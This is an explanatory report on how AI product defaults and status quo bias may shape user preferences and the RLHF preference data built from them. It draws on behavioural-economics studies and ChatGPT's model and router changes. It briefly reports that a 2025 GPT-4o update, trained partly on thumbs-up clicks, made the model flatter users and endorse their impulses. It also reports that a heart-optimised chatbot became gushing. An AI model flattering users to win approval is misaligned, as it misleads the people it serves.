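# How AI Output Defaults Affect User Preferences and the Preference Data Used in Training

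## What is a default in an AI system, and how do user preferences become training data?

A default in an AI system is what the system does or shows when the user specifies nothing. A person who opens a chatbot and types a question without changing any settings gets an answer from a model the company picked, with a length and tone that the company's training produced. Most software has defaults, but AI developers also train later models partly on records of what people chose, rated or rejected while using earlier ones. If a default changes what people choose, and those choices are then used in training, a developer trying to learn what users want may partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier settings. Whether that happens, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

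### Three kinds of default

The simplest kind of default is a preselected model or setting. When OpenAI released GPT‑5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default in ChatGPT for signed-in users, replacing five older models. Paying users could still pick the slower "GPT‑5 Thinking" from a menu, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The same release added four preset personalities, including Cynic and Nerd, but users kept the standard one unless they turned on another.

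Another kind of default is the usual length, tone and layout of an answer. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's 2026 textbook on training language models, compares two replies to a question about sleeping better. An early language model gives one sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other reply gives similar advice with a bold heading, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. The user asked for neither layout. Anyone can request a single sentence instead, but users have to think of this themselves because no menu lists the option.

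The last kind of default is a suggestion or draft already on the screen. An email program offers the next few words in grey, or a chatbot writes the first version of a cover letter, which the applicant then edits. The user can accept the text with a keystroke or by doing nothing, but has to write their own words to replace it.

A chatbot's default way of answering comes from training, and to a fair extent it reflects what earlier rounds of feedback rewarded. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has learned only to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces the right name and then continues with unrelated text about executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training that includes human-preference methods, answers in two sentences.

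### From comparisons to a trained model

The central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version that became standard, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained the language model GPT‑3 to imitate those answers. RLHF starts from the resulting model and has four steps.

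The model first writes several responses to each prompt, between four and nine in the InstructGPT work. Contractors then rank the responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings this way for about 33,000 prompts.

Next the researchers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the rankings is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

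```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))
```

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Put the other way round, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the scores. Only differences matter: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising

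```
loss = −average of log P(chosen over rejected)
```

Suppose raters pick a bulleted answer over an otherwise equal plain one 70% of the time. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is then the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the raters have always liked bullets or started liking them last month after using a chatbot.

In the last step the language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

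```
average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the new model's responses. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model but limits how much training can increase the reward. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and without it, training produces responses that score well but that no rater would like.

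The single score is a strong simplification. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course built on the textbook, Lambert points out that economists can justify one utility number per option only if preferences obey certain axioms, and argues that human preferences over model outputs satisfy essentially none of them. These preferences depend on framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A), and change during and after labelling.

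Developers can also repeat the whole procedure by collecting comparisons on the improved model, fitting a new reward model and training again. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that training works best on comparisons between outputs of the current model family, and that Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Raters therefore judge answers written in the model's default style, and their ratings then adjust that style. They can only choose among the answers they are shown, so if all the candidates use bullet points, no ranking can record a preference against bullet points.

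User preferences can enter training data through prompts as well as ratings. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT versions on OpenAI's test page. Prompts sent to plain GPT‑3 were generally not written as instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues thought this difference probably put GPT‑3 at a disadvantage in their tests. People had written prompts to suit the model they were using, and those prompts set the range of tasks for the next model.

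### Where preference data comes from

Preference data are records of which model outputs people chose, rated, edited or rejected. Each kind of record captures something different, but in every case the person is responding to output the system has already shown them.

| Source | What the record holds | What the person was reacting to |
|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | A ranking or graded choice, made under written instructions | Several outputs, often from the model in training or a close relative |
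| Thumbs up or down | One positive or negative mark | One answer, with no alternative beside it |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers the user picked | Two answers, sometimes nearly identical |
| Edits | The difference between the draft and the text the user kept | The draft |
| Regenerations | A request for another try, without a reason | The first answer |
| Model switches | A move from one model to another | The model that the product had selected |

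Hired raters give the most orderly data, but they are a small and particular group. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. With that much disagreement, a systematic shift of a few percentage points could go unnoticed.

Choices by ordinary users are far more plentiful, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is not necessarily used for training. Lambert notes that some companies use such data only to compare models. Others do train on users' choices inside a product. GPT‑5 launched with a router, a component that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model handles each request. OpenAI said it continuously trains the router on live signals, including when users switch models, how often they prefer particular responses, and measured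 correctness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users, whose questions then went to GPT‑5.2 Instant by default.

The router statement is about the component that picks a model and doesn't cover what data is used to train the models that write the answers. Switching data is also ambiguous, because a user who never switches may be content or may never have opened the menu, and the log looks the same in both cases.

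The best documentation of how user feedback trains the answering models comes from a mistake by OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT‑4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI disclosed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the model before its release had appeared to like it.

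Meta has deliberately used user reactions as training data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The hearts are concentrated in companionship-style chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them to say goodbye. The team then trained versions of a Llama model with different weights on predicted hearts and gave them to randomly assigned users. The version with the heaviest weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline and had a noticeably more positive, bubbly tone. Optimizing too strongly for hearts produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

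Han and colleagues also name signals they could have used instead, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message and whether the user returns the next day. Edits and regenerations appear neither in that list nor in OpenAI's two accounts. Products can easily log both, but it is only a plausible guess that they are used in training.

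The Meta experiment is good evidence that recorded reactions can change a model's usual tone. The GPT‑4o episode suggests the same, though its cause is less certain. Neither company tested whether earlier exposure to chatbots had shaped those reactions.

### How much of training rests on human preferences

Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of the preference labels used to train the latest models comes from humans rather than AI. Public information suggests that reliance on human judgement has fallen considerably since InstructGPT, more at some stages of training than at others.

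Lambert's *Lecture 7* reports that AI-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers that models imitate before preference training. Preference labels still come from both people and AI. A human comparison costs roughly $1 to $10 or more, while an AI-written one costs less than a cent. AI feedback became the usual choice after some early doubt, but the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Later research favours sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI.

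Developers can do without preference data when a program can check the answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as keeping the training objective of RLHF but replacing the reward model with an automatic check. A correct solution to a mathematical problem earns the reward whether or not people like its style. The Chinese company DeepSeek has extended the idea to tasks without a checkable answer. For the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it dropped the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. Instead, the language model itself grades responses against written criteria, using only a minimal set of human annotations.

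Automatic checks cover mathematics, code and precise instructions, but tone, length and layout have no correct value to check against. The RLHF Book describes preference training as largely about style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Human preferences, or an AI judge's imitation of them, therefore probably have the most influence on the usual tone, length and layout of an answer.

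AI judges tend to favour text they wrote. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that AI-written labels have low noise but high bias, while human labels have the reverse. An AI judge could therefore reinforce a house style without any user changing their mind, so evidence of this reinforcement would not show that people's preferences had changed.

### A chain of four links

For a default to strengthen itself through its users, four things have to happen, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

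1. People keep the default. The quantity to measure is the default effect: the rise in the share of people who end up with an option when it is the one they get by doing nothing. Usage figures cannot establish it alone, since a default may be popular on its merits. A clean test gives randomly chosen groups different defaults and compares where they end up.
2. Exposure to the default changes people's requests, writing or taste. Here the test needs groups that saw different outputs, and a measurement taken later, once the default is off the screen. Without the later measurement, researchers cannot tell preference drift, a lasting change in what people request or like, from an anchored rating, which moves with what the rater saw at that moment and may not outlast the task.
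3. The change enters preference data. Someone has to show that developers train on the records in question, and that people with and without the exposure judge the same outputs differently. Contamination is the name for the result: anchored ratings or preference drift inside data that developers treat as independent evidence of what people want.
4. Training on that data strengthens the default. The direct test trains two models that differ only in whether the raters had the exposure, then compares how far each leans towards the old default.

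Defaults can affect training data without passing through every link in the chain. Hired raters don't choose the model whose outputs they rate, so the first link does not apply to them. An anchored rating can also contaminate a dataset even if the rater's taste soon returns to normal. The size of each effect matters as much as its direction, because an effect that is real at every link can still shrink along the way until it barely changes the final model.

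## Why do people stick with defaults, and how large are the effects?

Most evidence on defaults comes from studies of pensions, insurance and organ donation, and much of it predates chatbots by decades. These studies mainly measure how often people keep an option they did not choose. Far fewer test whether people come to prefer that option, which matters more for training data.

### The founding experiments

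Status quo bias means favouring the current option because it is current, beyond what its merits or the cost of switching explain. To test for it, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one version of a question, the student had inherited money and had to pick one of four investments. In another, a large part of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and the student could leave it there or move it at negligible cost. Each student saw only one version. Across all the questions, an option's share of the choices depended on its position roughly like this:

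```
share as the status quo        = 0.17 + 0.83 × (share in the neutral version)
share when another option is   =        0.83 × (share in the neutral version)
```

One way to read the equations is that about one person in six takes whatever is already in place, and everyone else chooses as they would have anyway. When two options are equally popular, the one presented as the status quo gets 58.5% of the choices. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10% would pick in the neutral version rises to about 25%, while one that 80% would pick rises only to 83%.

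Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with 627 American participants, using methods fixed in advance. The bias appeared again for a budget, an investment and a job offer, but not clearly for the colour of a car, which is probably the closest of the four to a preference about how a chatbot's answer looks. The colour results were also mixed in the original study. With four colours on offer, the share choosing red rose from 22% in the neutral version to 53% when red was the status quo, but when students chose between silver and red, the status quo made little difference.

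Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health plans of Harvard employees. In every age group, the old Blue Cross plan was two to four times as popular among people who had enrolled before 1980 as among recent arrivals, who had no current plan to stick with. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in an ordinary year. Some employees may have stayed to keep their doctor, which is a practical reason rather than a bias. When Harvard added a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan, 466 people moved to it from the standard one, far more than moved to any of the unfamiliar plans. People may leave a default more readily for something similar.

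Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift toward a value they saw beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel was plainly irrelevant to the question.

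Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested a more realistic anchor by asking students to decide how much water a town should get during a shortage. The students first read that an earlier commissioner had allowed the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, and their average allocations were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 acre-feet thus raised the average allocation by about 47,000. The usual length of a chatbot's answers could plausibly act as an anchor too. Someone who has read 400-word replies all week might start from 400 words when asked how long a good reply should be, then adjust.

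The classic study of real defaults involving real money is Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). New employees at an American company originally had to sign up if they wanted to join its pension plan. The company then began enrolling them automatically unless they objected. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change, compared with 49% among those hired in the year before it. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the company's default contribution rate and fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

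The best-known figures on defaults come from organ donation. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) argues that people form their decision about donation in response to the question, so its form influences the answer. In an online experiment published in 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people whether they would be donors. When people started as non-donors and had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they started as donors and could opt out, 82% stayed. With no default, 79% agreed. Compared with having no default, the opt-out default barely changed the result because most people were willing anyway, while the opt-in default roughly halved the share who agreed.

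Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent to organ donation averaged 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries, as recounted in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). But the 98% are people who did nothing, like users who never opened the model menu. Dallacker and colleagues followed five countries that switched to opt-out and found no rise in donations from people who had died. Families can often still refuse, and hospitals need trained staff and transplant coordinators. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) is more favourable to opt-out systems, though it also treats the default as one factor among many.

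### Effort, endorsement and loss

Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects: effort, implied endorsement, and loss relative to the default. They predict different things for a chatbot.

The effort explanation is that people keep defaults because changing a setting takes work. If this is the main reason, fewer people should keep the default model when the model menu is beside the message box than when it is deep in the settings, and their opinion of the company should make no difference. The effort of changing the style is harder to judge, because typing "keep it short" takes two seconds for anyone who thinks of it, but they may have to type it again in the next conversation.

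Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. A user who assumes that the company knows which model suits most questions has a sensible reason to keep the default. The default effect should be larger among newcomers, who know least about the alternatives, and it should shrink if users learn that the company chose the model to save money. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

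The loss explanation assumes that people count gains and losses from what they already have and weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Suppose bulleted answers are easier to scan, plain paragraphs are easier to follow, and each advantage is worth 1 unit. If losses count double, a user accustomed to bullets sees a switch to paragraphs as a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, and stays with bullets. A user accustomed to paragraphs stays with paragraphs for the same reason. Existing users should therefore resist a change in either direction, while someone who has never used a chatbot should have no preference.

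These explanations also differ in what we can infer about a user who keeps the default. If the reason is effort, we learn only that any preference for another option was too weak to be worth the effort of switching. If the reason is endorsement, the choice mostly reflects trust in the company. If the reason is loss aversion, the user does prefer the current option, but would have preferred the other one if it had been the default.

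Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare these explanations across existing experiments by having two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Effects were larger where people would probably see the default as a recommendation (by 0.32 standard deviations per step on a scale from 0 to 2) or as the existing state of affairs (by 0.31). The effort ratings did not predict the size of the effect. However, the coders were guessing at what participants thought, and few of the experiments made switching difficult. Chile, by contrast, once began requiring a notarised statement from anyone who wanted to opt out of organ donation. The safest conclusion is that defaults can affect choices even when switching takes little effort, as they did for Johnson and Goldstein's online participants, who could change their answer with one click.

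### How large is the effect?

The usual estimate of the size of default effects comes from the same meta-analysis. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets (73,675 participants) that compared opt-out defaults with opt-in ones. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people choosing it by about 27 percentage points.

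The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two ran the other way. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of this variation, and the coders' ratings and the type of decision together explained little of the rest. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. The search for studies ended in May 2017, long before ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear whether the larger effect on consumer choices extends to chatbots, which are also consumer products.

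Researchers also dispute whether published averages in this field mean much. A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 nudge studies, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and the review *Emotion Beyond Bias* gives the average effect as 0.43 standard deviations. Such averages are inflated because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the Mertens data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found no remaining evidence of an effect. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Daniel Goldstein, who had worked on the organ donation studies, also disagreed with the Mertens interpretation in *No reason to expect large and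 consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic studies with trials run by "nudge units", organisations that apply these methods in practice. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. *RCTs to Scale: Comprehensive Evidence from Two Nudge Units*, their paper on the comparison, suggests that publication bias may explain much of the gap.

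It is unclear how far this criticism applies to defaults, because the disputed averages mix them with many other nudges, and defaults tend to have larger effects. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations for defaults, against 0.28 for all the interventions it covers, but the default figure is based on only 14 effects and its confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias, and their correction raised their estimate to 0.80 because the method indicated that large effects were missing from the literature. This is only weak reassurance, since such checks are unreliable when studies differ this much.

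Stronger evidence for default effects doesn't depend on which small experiments were published. Madrian and Shea used a company's pension records, and Xiao and colleagues registered their plans before collecting data. It seems safe to say that default effects exist and can be large. The 27-point average is much less certain and isn't a sound basis for predicting the effect of a default in a particular AI product.

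Default effects may be smaller in ordinary use when people take longer to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) tested earlier researchers' description of these effects as "powerful and law-like" in four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had more influence when people decided quickly, and the paper describes their advantage at longer decision times as "trivial or nonexistent". A person typing a quick question to a chatbot is probably closer to the quick condition than someone choosing a model for a company.

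Defaults can have smaller effects in the long run than early results suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine companies introduced automatic pension features with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from the first year, as early studies had done, suggests that the features raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the team's fullest estimate is 0.6%. Part of the difference comes from behavior that has no counterpart in a chatbot, such as workers cashing out their pensions when they change jobs. But employees without the automatic features also raised their own contributions over time, closing much of the gap with employees who had them.

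Some of the companies increased contributions each year unless the employee objected. In a wider sample of 21 companies that did this, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. An earlier study had reported 85% acceptance, mostly without data on whether contributions went up. A default effect measured in a product's first weeks could be just as misleading.

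*Emotion Beyond Bias* adds that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option. This seems to conflict with Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations, in which unpopular options gained most from being the status quo. Both could be true if options are often unpopular because few people have thought about them, but this is speculation.

### Keeping an option and coming to like it

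A person can keep a default for years without coming to like it more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe an advertising stunt that came close to testing this. In 1980, the Schlitz brewery served its own beer and Budweiser in unmarked containers to panels of 100 loyal Budweiser drinkers on live television. Between 45% and 55% said they preferred Schlitz. Long loyalty to Budweiser had evidently not given them a strong preference for its taste, though the split would also be about even if few of them could tell the beers apart.

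*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites a more controlled example, a 2025 experiment in which people played a game that involved taking tokens from a shared pool. A pre-filled number changed how much they took at first, but its effect faded over repeated rounds after the experimenters removed the number. The default had changed people's behaviour but apparently not their preferences. The paper's own experiments show that language models also follow pre-filled numbers, though much less when the prompt invites them to pick whatever number they prefer. AI judges that label training data may therefore be influenced by defaults too.

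Liking is harder to measure when people have no settled preference. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the likely win but then put a higher price on the other bet, which is inconsistent with any fixed ranking of the two. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the other bet higher every time they had chosen the likely win.

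In a 1995 review of such findings, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, so the way they are asked affects the answer. The same could happen with feedback on a chatbot. Users might favour one style when choosing between responses side by side and another when giving each response a separate thumbs-up rating, even if nobody made a mistake or changed their mind.

If people construct preferences on the spot, an accidental starting point might shape them for a long time. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in 2003 by asking students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for items such as a bottle of wine, and then asking for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more. Yet each student's prices were sensible relative to one another, with better wine priced above ordinary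 wine. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness. If the same happens with chatbots, a user's first system would set their idea of a normal answer, and their later ratings would be consistent with each other but all shifted in the same direction.

The pricing result has not replicated well. Xiao and colleagues list one successful replication, from 2010, and two later challenges. Experiments published in 2012 found only weak effects of anchors on prices, and a 2014 replication of a related experiment, on payment for listening to unpleasant noise, found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Anchoring of factual estimates, as with the wheel of fortune, has replicated much more reliably. An anchor on a screen will therefore probably shift someone's judgement at that moment, but there is little reason to expect a lasting change in what they value.

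Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people rate things more favourably simply after encountering them more often, which is known as the mere-exposure effect. His experiments used nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, and participants saw some of them up to 25 times. People see a default more often than its alternatives, so Xiao and colleagues include mere exposure among the possible causes of status quo bias. The effect implies that chatbot users would come to like bullets more after hundreds of bulleted answers, even if changing the format took no effort and they didn't see the default as a recommendation.

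But Zajonc's materials meant nothing to the participants and had no practical use. A chatbot's style can help or irritate users, and an irritating habit might bother them more with repetition.

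## Do users keep the defaults of AI products, and do their requests change?

In August 2025 OpenAI changed one of ChatGPT's defaults for hundreds of millions of people. Until then, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select it. GPT‑5 came with a router that sent some questions to a reasoning model automatically. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT‑4o.

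The rise was at least 6 percentage points for free users and 17 for Plus subscribers. Neither is comparable with the 27-point average from default experiments outside AI, because the router sent only some questions to the reasoning model. The figures show that a default can greatly change what people receive, but they are weaker evidence of what people wanted, since users had not asked for the slower model and may not have noticed it.

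Other factors may have contributed to the rise. In the same days, OpenAI repaired faults in the routing and raised its usage limits, according to Fortune (2025), so subscribers who had been rationing the reasoning model could use it more freely. Subscribers could also still select GPT‑5 Thinking manually, and Altman's 24% presumably includes those who did. The heavily publicised release probably drew people back to try harder questions than usual. These explanations fit the subscribers better than the free users, whose use rose at least sevenfold, but Altman's figures include no comparison group that kept the old arrangement.

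Free users had the router for only four months. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI switched it off for them and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They could still get a reasoning model by selecting "Thinking" in the message box. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note, in which OpenAI said the purpose was "to maximize choice". The Decoder reports that OpenAI told WIRED these users preferred the standard chat. A source also told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, so the company had a reason to end the router whatever users thought of it.

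A user who dislikes a slow default model can switch to another, put up with it or use the product less, and a log of model switches records only the first of these. If WIRED's source is right, some users did use the product less. Those who remained would then look more content with the default than the original group had been.

The rollback was also a second natural test. If the default alone had produced the rise, free users' use of reasoning models should have fallen back to about 1% after 11 December. It would have stayed higher if many users had found that they liked the slower answers and selected Thinking themselves. Neither The Decoder nor Gizmodo gives the later figure. Even a low one would be ambiguous because, as Gizmodo points out, free users presumably had to select Thinking again on every visit.

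### ChatGPT's defaults in 2026

OpenAI has since changed the default several times. In May 2026 it switched the default to GPT‑5.5 Instant, which uses fewer emoji and less formatting, and let paying users keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. In August it moved free and Go users to GPT‑5.6 Luna and gave them a "Think" button for harder questions. Plus and Pro subscribers, who had GPT‑5.6 Sol, got a slider that sets how much thought goes into an answer.

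The August update also shortened the usual answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a user asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model replies with three bullet points and a long caveat about coastal mist, while the newer one answers in a few sentences.

In October OpenAI replaced these models with GPT‑6 Sol for Plus, Pro and business subscribers and GPT‑6 Luna for free and Go users. Both new models can choose the format of an answer, such as plain text, a diagram or a working calculator, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). By late November the default was GPT‑6.2 Sol, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT‑5.6 on 23 December, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026).

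A Plus subscriber who never changed a setting therefore had at least four default models between May and November. Few people now use any one model for long, which should limit how far their taste can shift towards its style, though successive models may share many habits. The August update also shows that a developer can deliberately reverse a default style, so a tendency towards longer or more heavily formatted answers need not continue just because earlier feedback rewarded it.

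On 9 October OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding product, that predicts the user's next message and places it in the message box. The feature is on by default, and pressing Tab accepts the suggestion. These users' requests will be partly the model's wording, so a change in them would not necessarily mean that the users had changed.

### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT‑5, it removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. After requests from paying customers, the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT‑4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI retired the model for good on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez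 (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold.

Either status quo bias or a real liking for GPT‑4o could produce such a protest. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, also mention the possibility that users found their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well, which would be a practical difficulty of switching rather than status quo bias. People may also have come to like GPT‑4o's style through using it, which would be preference drift.

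Unlabelled answers, like the unmarked beer in the Schlitz tasting, would help to separate these explanations. The comparison would have to include people who had never used either model, and it would also help to offer GPT‑4o to people already accustomed to GPT‑5. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Former GPT‑4o users, unlabelled answers | People new to both models, unlabelled answers | GPT‑5 users offered GPT‑4o |
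|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o suits them better | Prefer GPT‑4o | Prefer GPT‑4o | Many move |
| Using GPT‑4o changed their taste | Prefer GPT‑4o | No clear preference | Most stay |
| Status quo bias | No clear preference | No clear preference | Most stay |
| Their prompts were built around GPT‑4o | Prefer GPT‑4o only with their old prompts | No clear preference | Most stay |

The newcomers would need to use the model for purposes similar to the protesters', since a model that suits people who want company or help with fiction may not suit everyone. The test would also have to run for days, because warmth may matter little in a single answer.

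Usage figures are a poor measure of how many users were attached to GPT‑4o. OpenAI justified retiring the model by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But only paying subscribers could open the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Some users who preferred GPT‑4o may also have left ChatGPT by then. Still, in under six months GPT‑4o went from the model most people used to one that very few selected, which suggests that only a minority were strongly attached to it.

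*OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users protested again in November 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of GPT‑5.6, and complained that its replacement was inferior. OpenAI had tuned GPT‑5.6 to give shorter answers and to correct users when agreement would not help them, so its appeal was probably not the effusive warmth that people missed in GPT‑4o. If users object whenever a familiar model disappears, whatever its style, status quo bias or the effort of adjusting becomes a more likely cause. But ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so almost any model will have enough users who sincerely prefer it to make a noisy protest.

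### How users settle into ways of asking

Chat logs let researchers follow the same people over months. Most public research of this kind uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models through a website. Zhu and colleagues studied 139,535 of these conversations, from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked only at the opening message of each conversation and separated the task from the wording around it. In "Can you write a poem about rain, please?", the task is writing a poem about rain, and "can you" and "please" are the wording around it.

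They then turned each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A message counted as a new kind of task or wording if it was far enough from everything the user had written before. For the 2,032 most regular users, the average number of kinds after n conversations followed two simple curves:

```
kinds of task     ≈ 0.645 × n + 0.90
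kinds of wording  ≈ 1.004 × ln(n + 0.77) + 0.45
```

People kept bringing new tasks but worded them in much the same few ways. The curves show about 4 kinds of task and 2 kinds of wording after five conversations, and about 14 kinds of task but only 3 or 4 kinds of wording after twenty.

Users did become more consistent in how they asked, at least to some extent. As they gained experience, each opening message became more like the ones just before it, and this trend almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues shuffled the order of each user's conversations. The flattening curve is weaker evidence and does not by itself prove that users changed. Someone with three fixed ways of asking from the first day would also seem to add new ones quickly and then stop, because a researcher needs several messages to see all three.

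Users' early wording also predicted their later wording. Of 1,911 users, 318 wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations, and they used it 29% of the time afterwards. The other 1,593 used it 2.5% of the time, a ratio of nearly 12. Across the 13 words and phrases that Zhu and colleagues chose, the ratio ranged from 5.7 for "I" to 49.4 for the greeting "hi". For comparison, the ratio was about 2 for the letter "b" and for the comma.

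The obvious explanation is that polite people write politely from the start. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a statistical model that gives each user their own underlying tendency to use a word. They still found a large effect of early use, which they described as priming. However, the model can't really separate priming from general politeness. Whether somebody wrote "please" in their first five conversations is a fixed fact about that person, like their general politeness, and the model is built on the assumption that the two are unrelated. If they are related, the estimated effect of early use includes the effect of a lifelong habit. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that logs of this kind can't establish cause.

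The same statistical model is more useful for measuring change. It estimates how the odds of using each word shift with each additional conversation. The shifts are tiny for common words: over fifty conversations, the odds of "please" rise by about 3% and those of "can you" fall by about 10%. Some rarer words shifted more. The odds of "your" fell by more than half, but only 31 people had used it early on.

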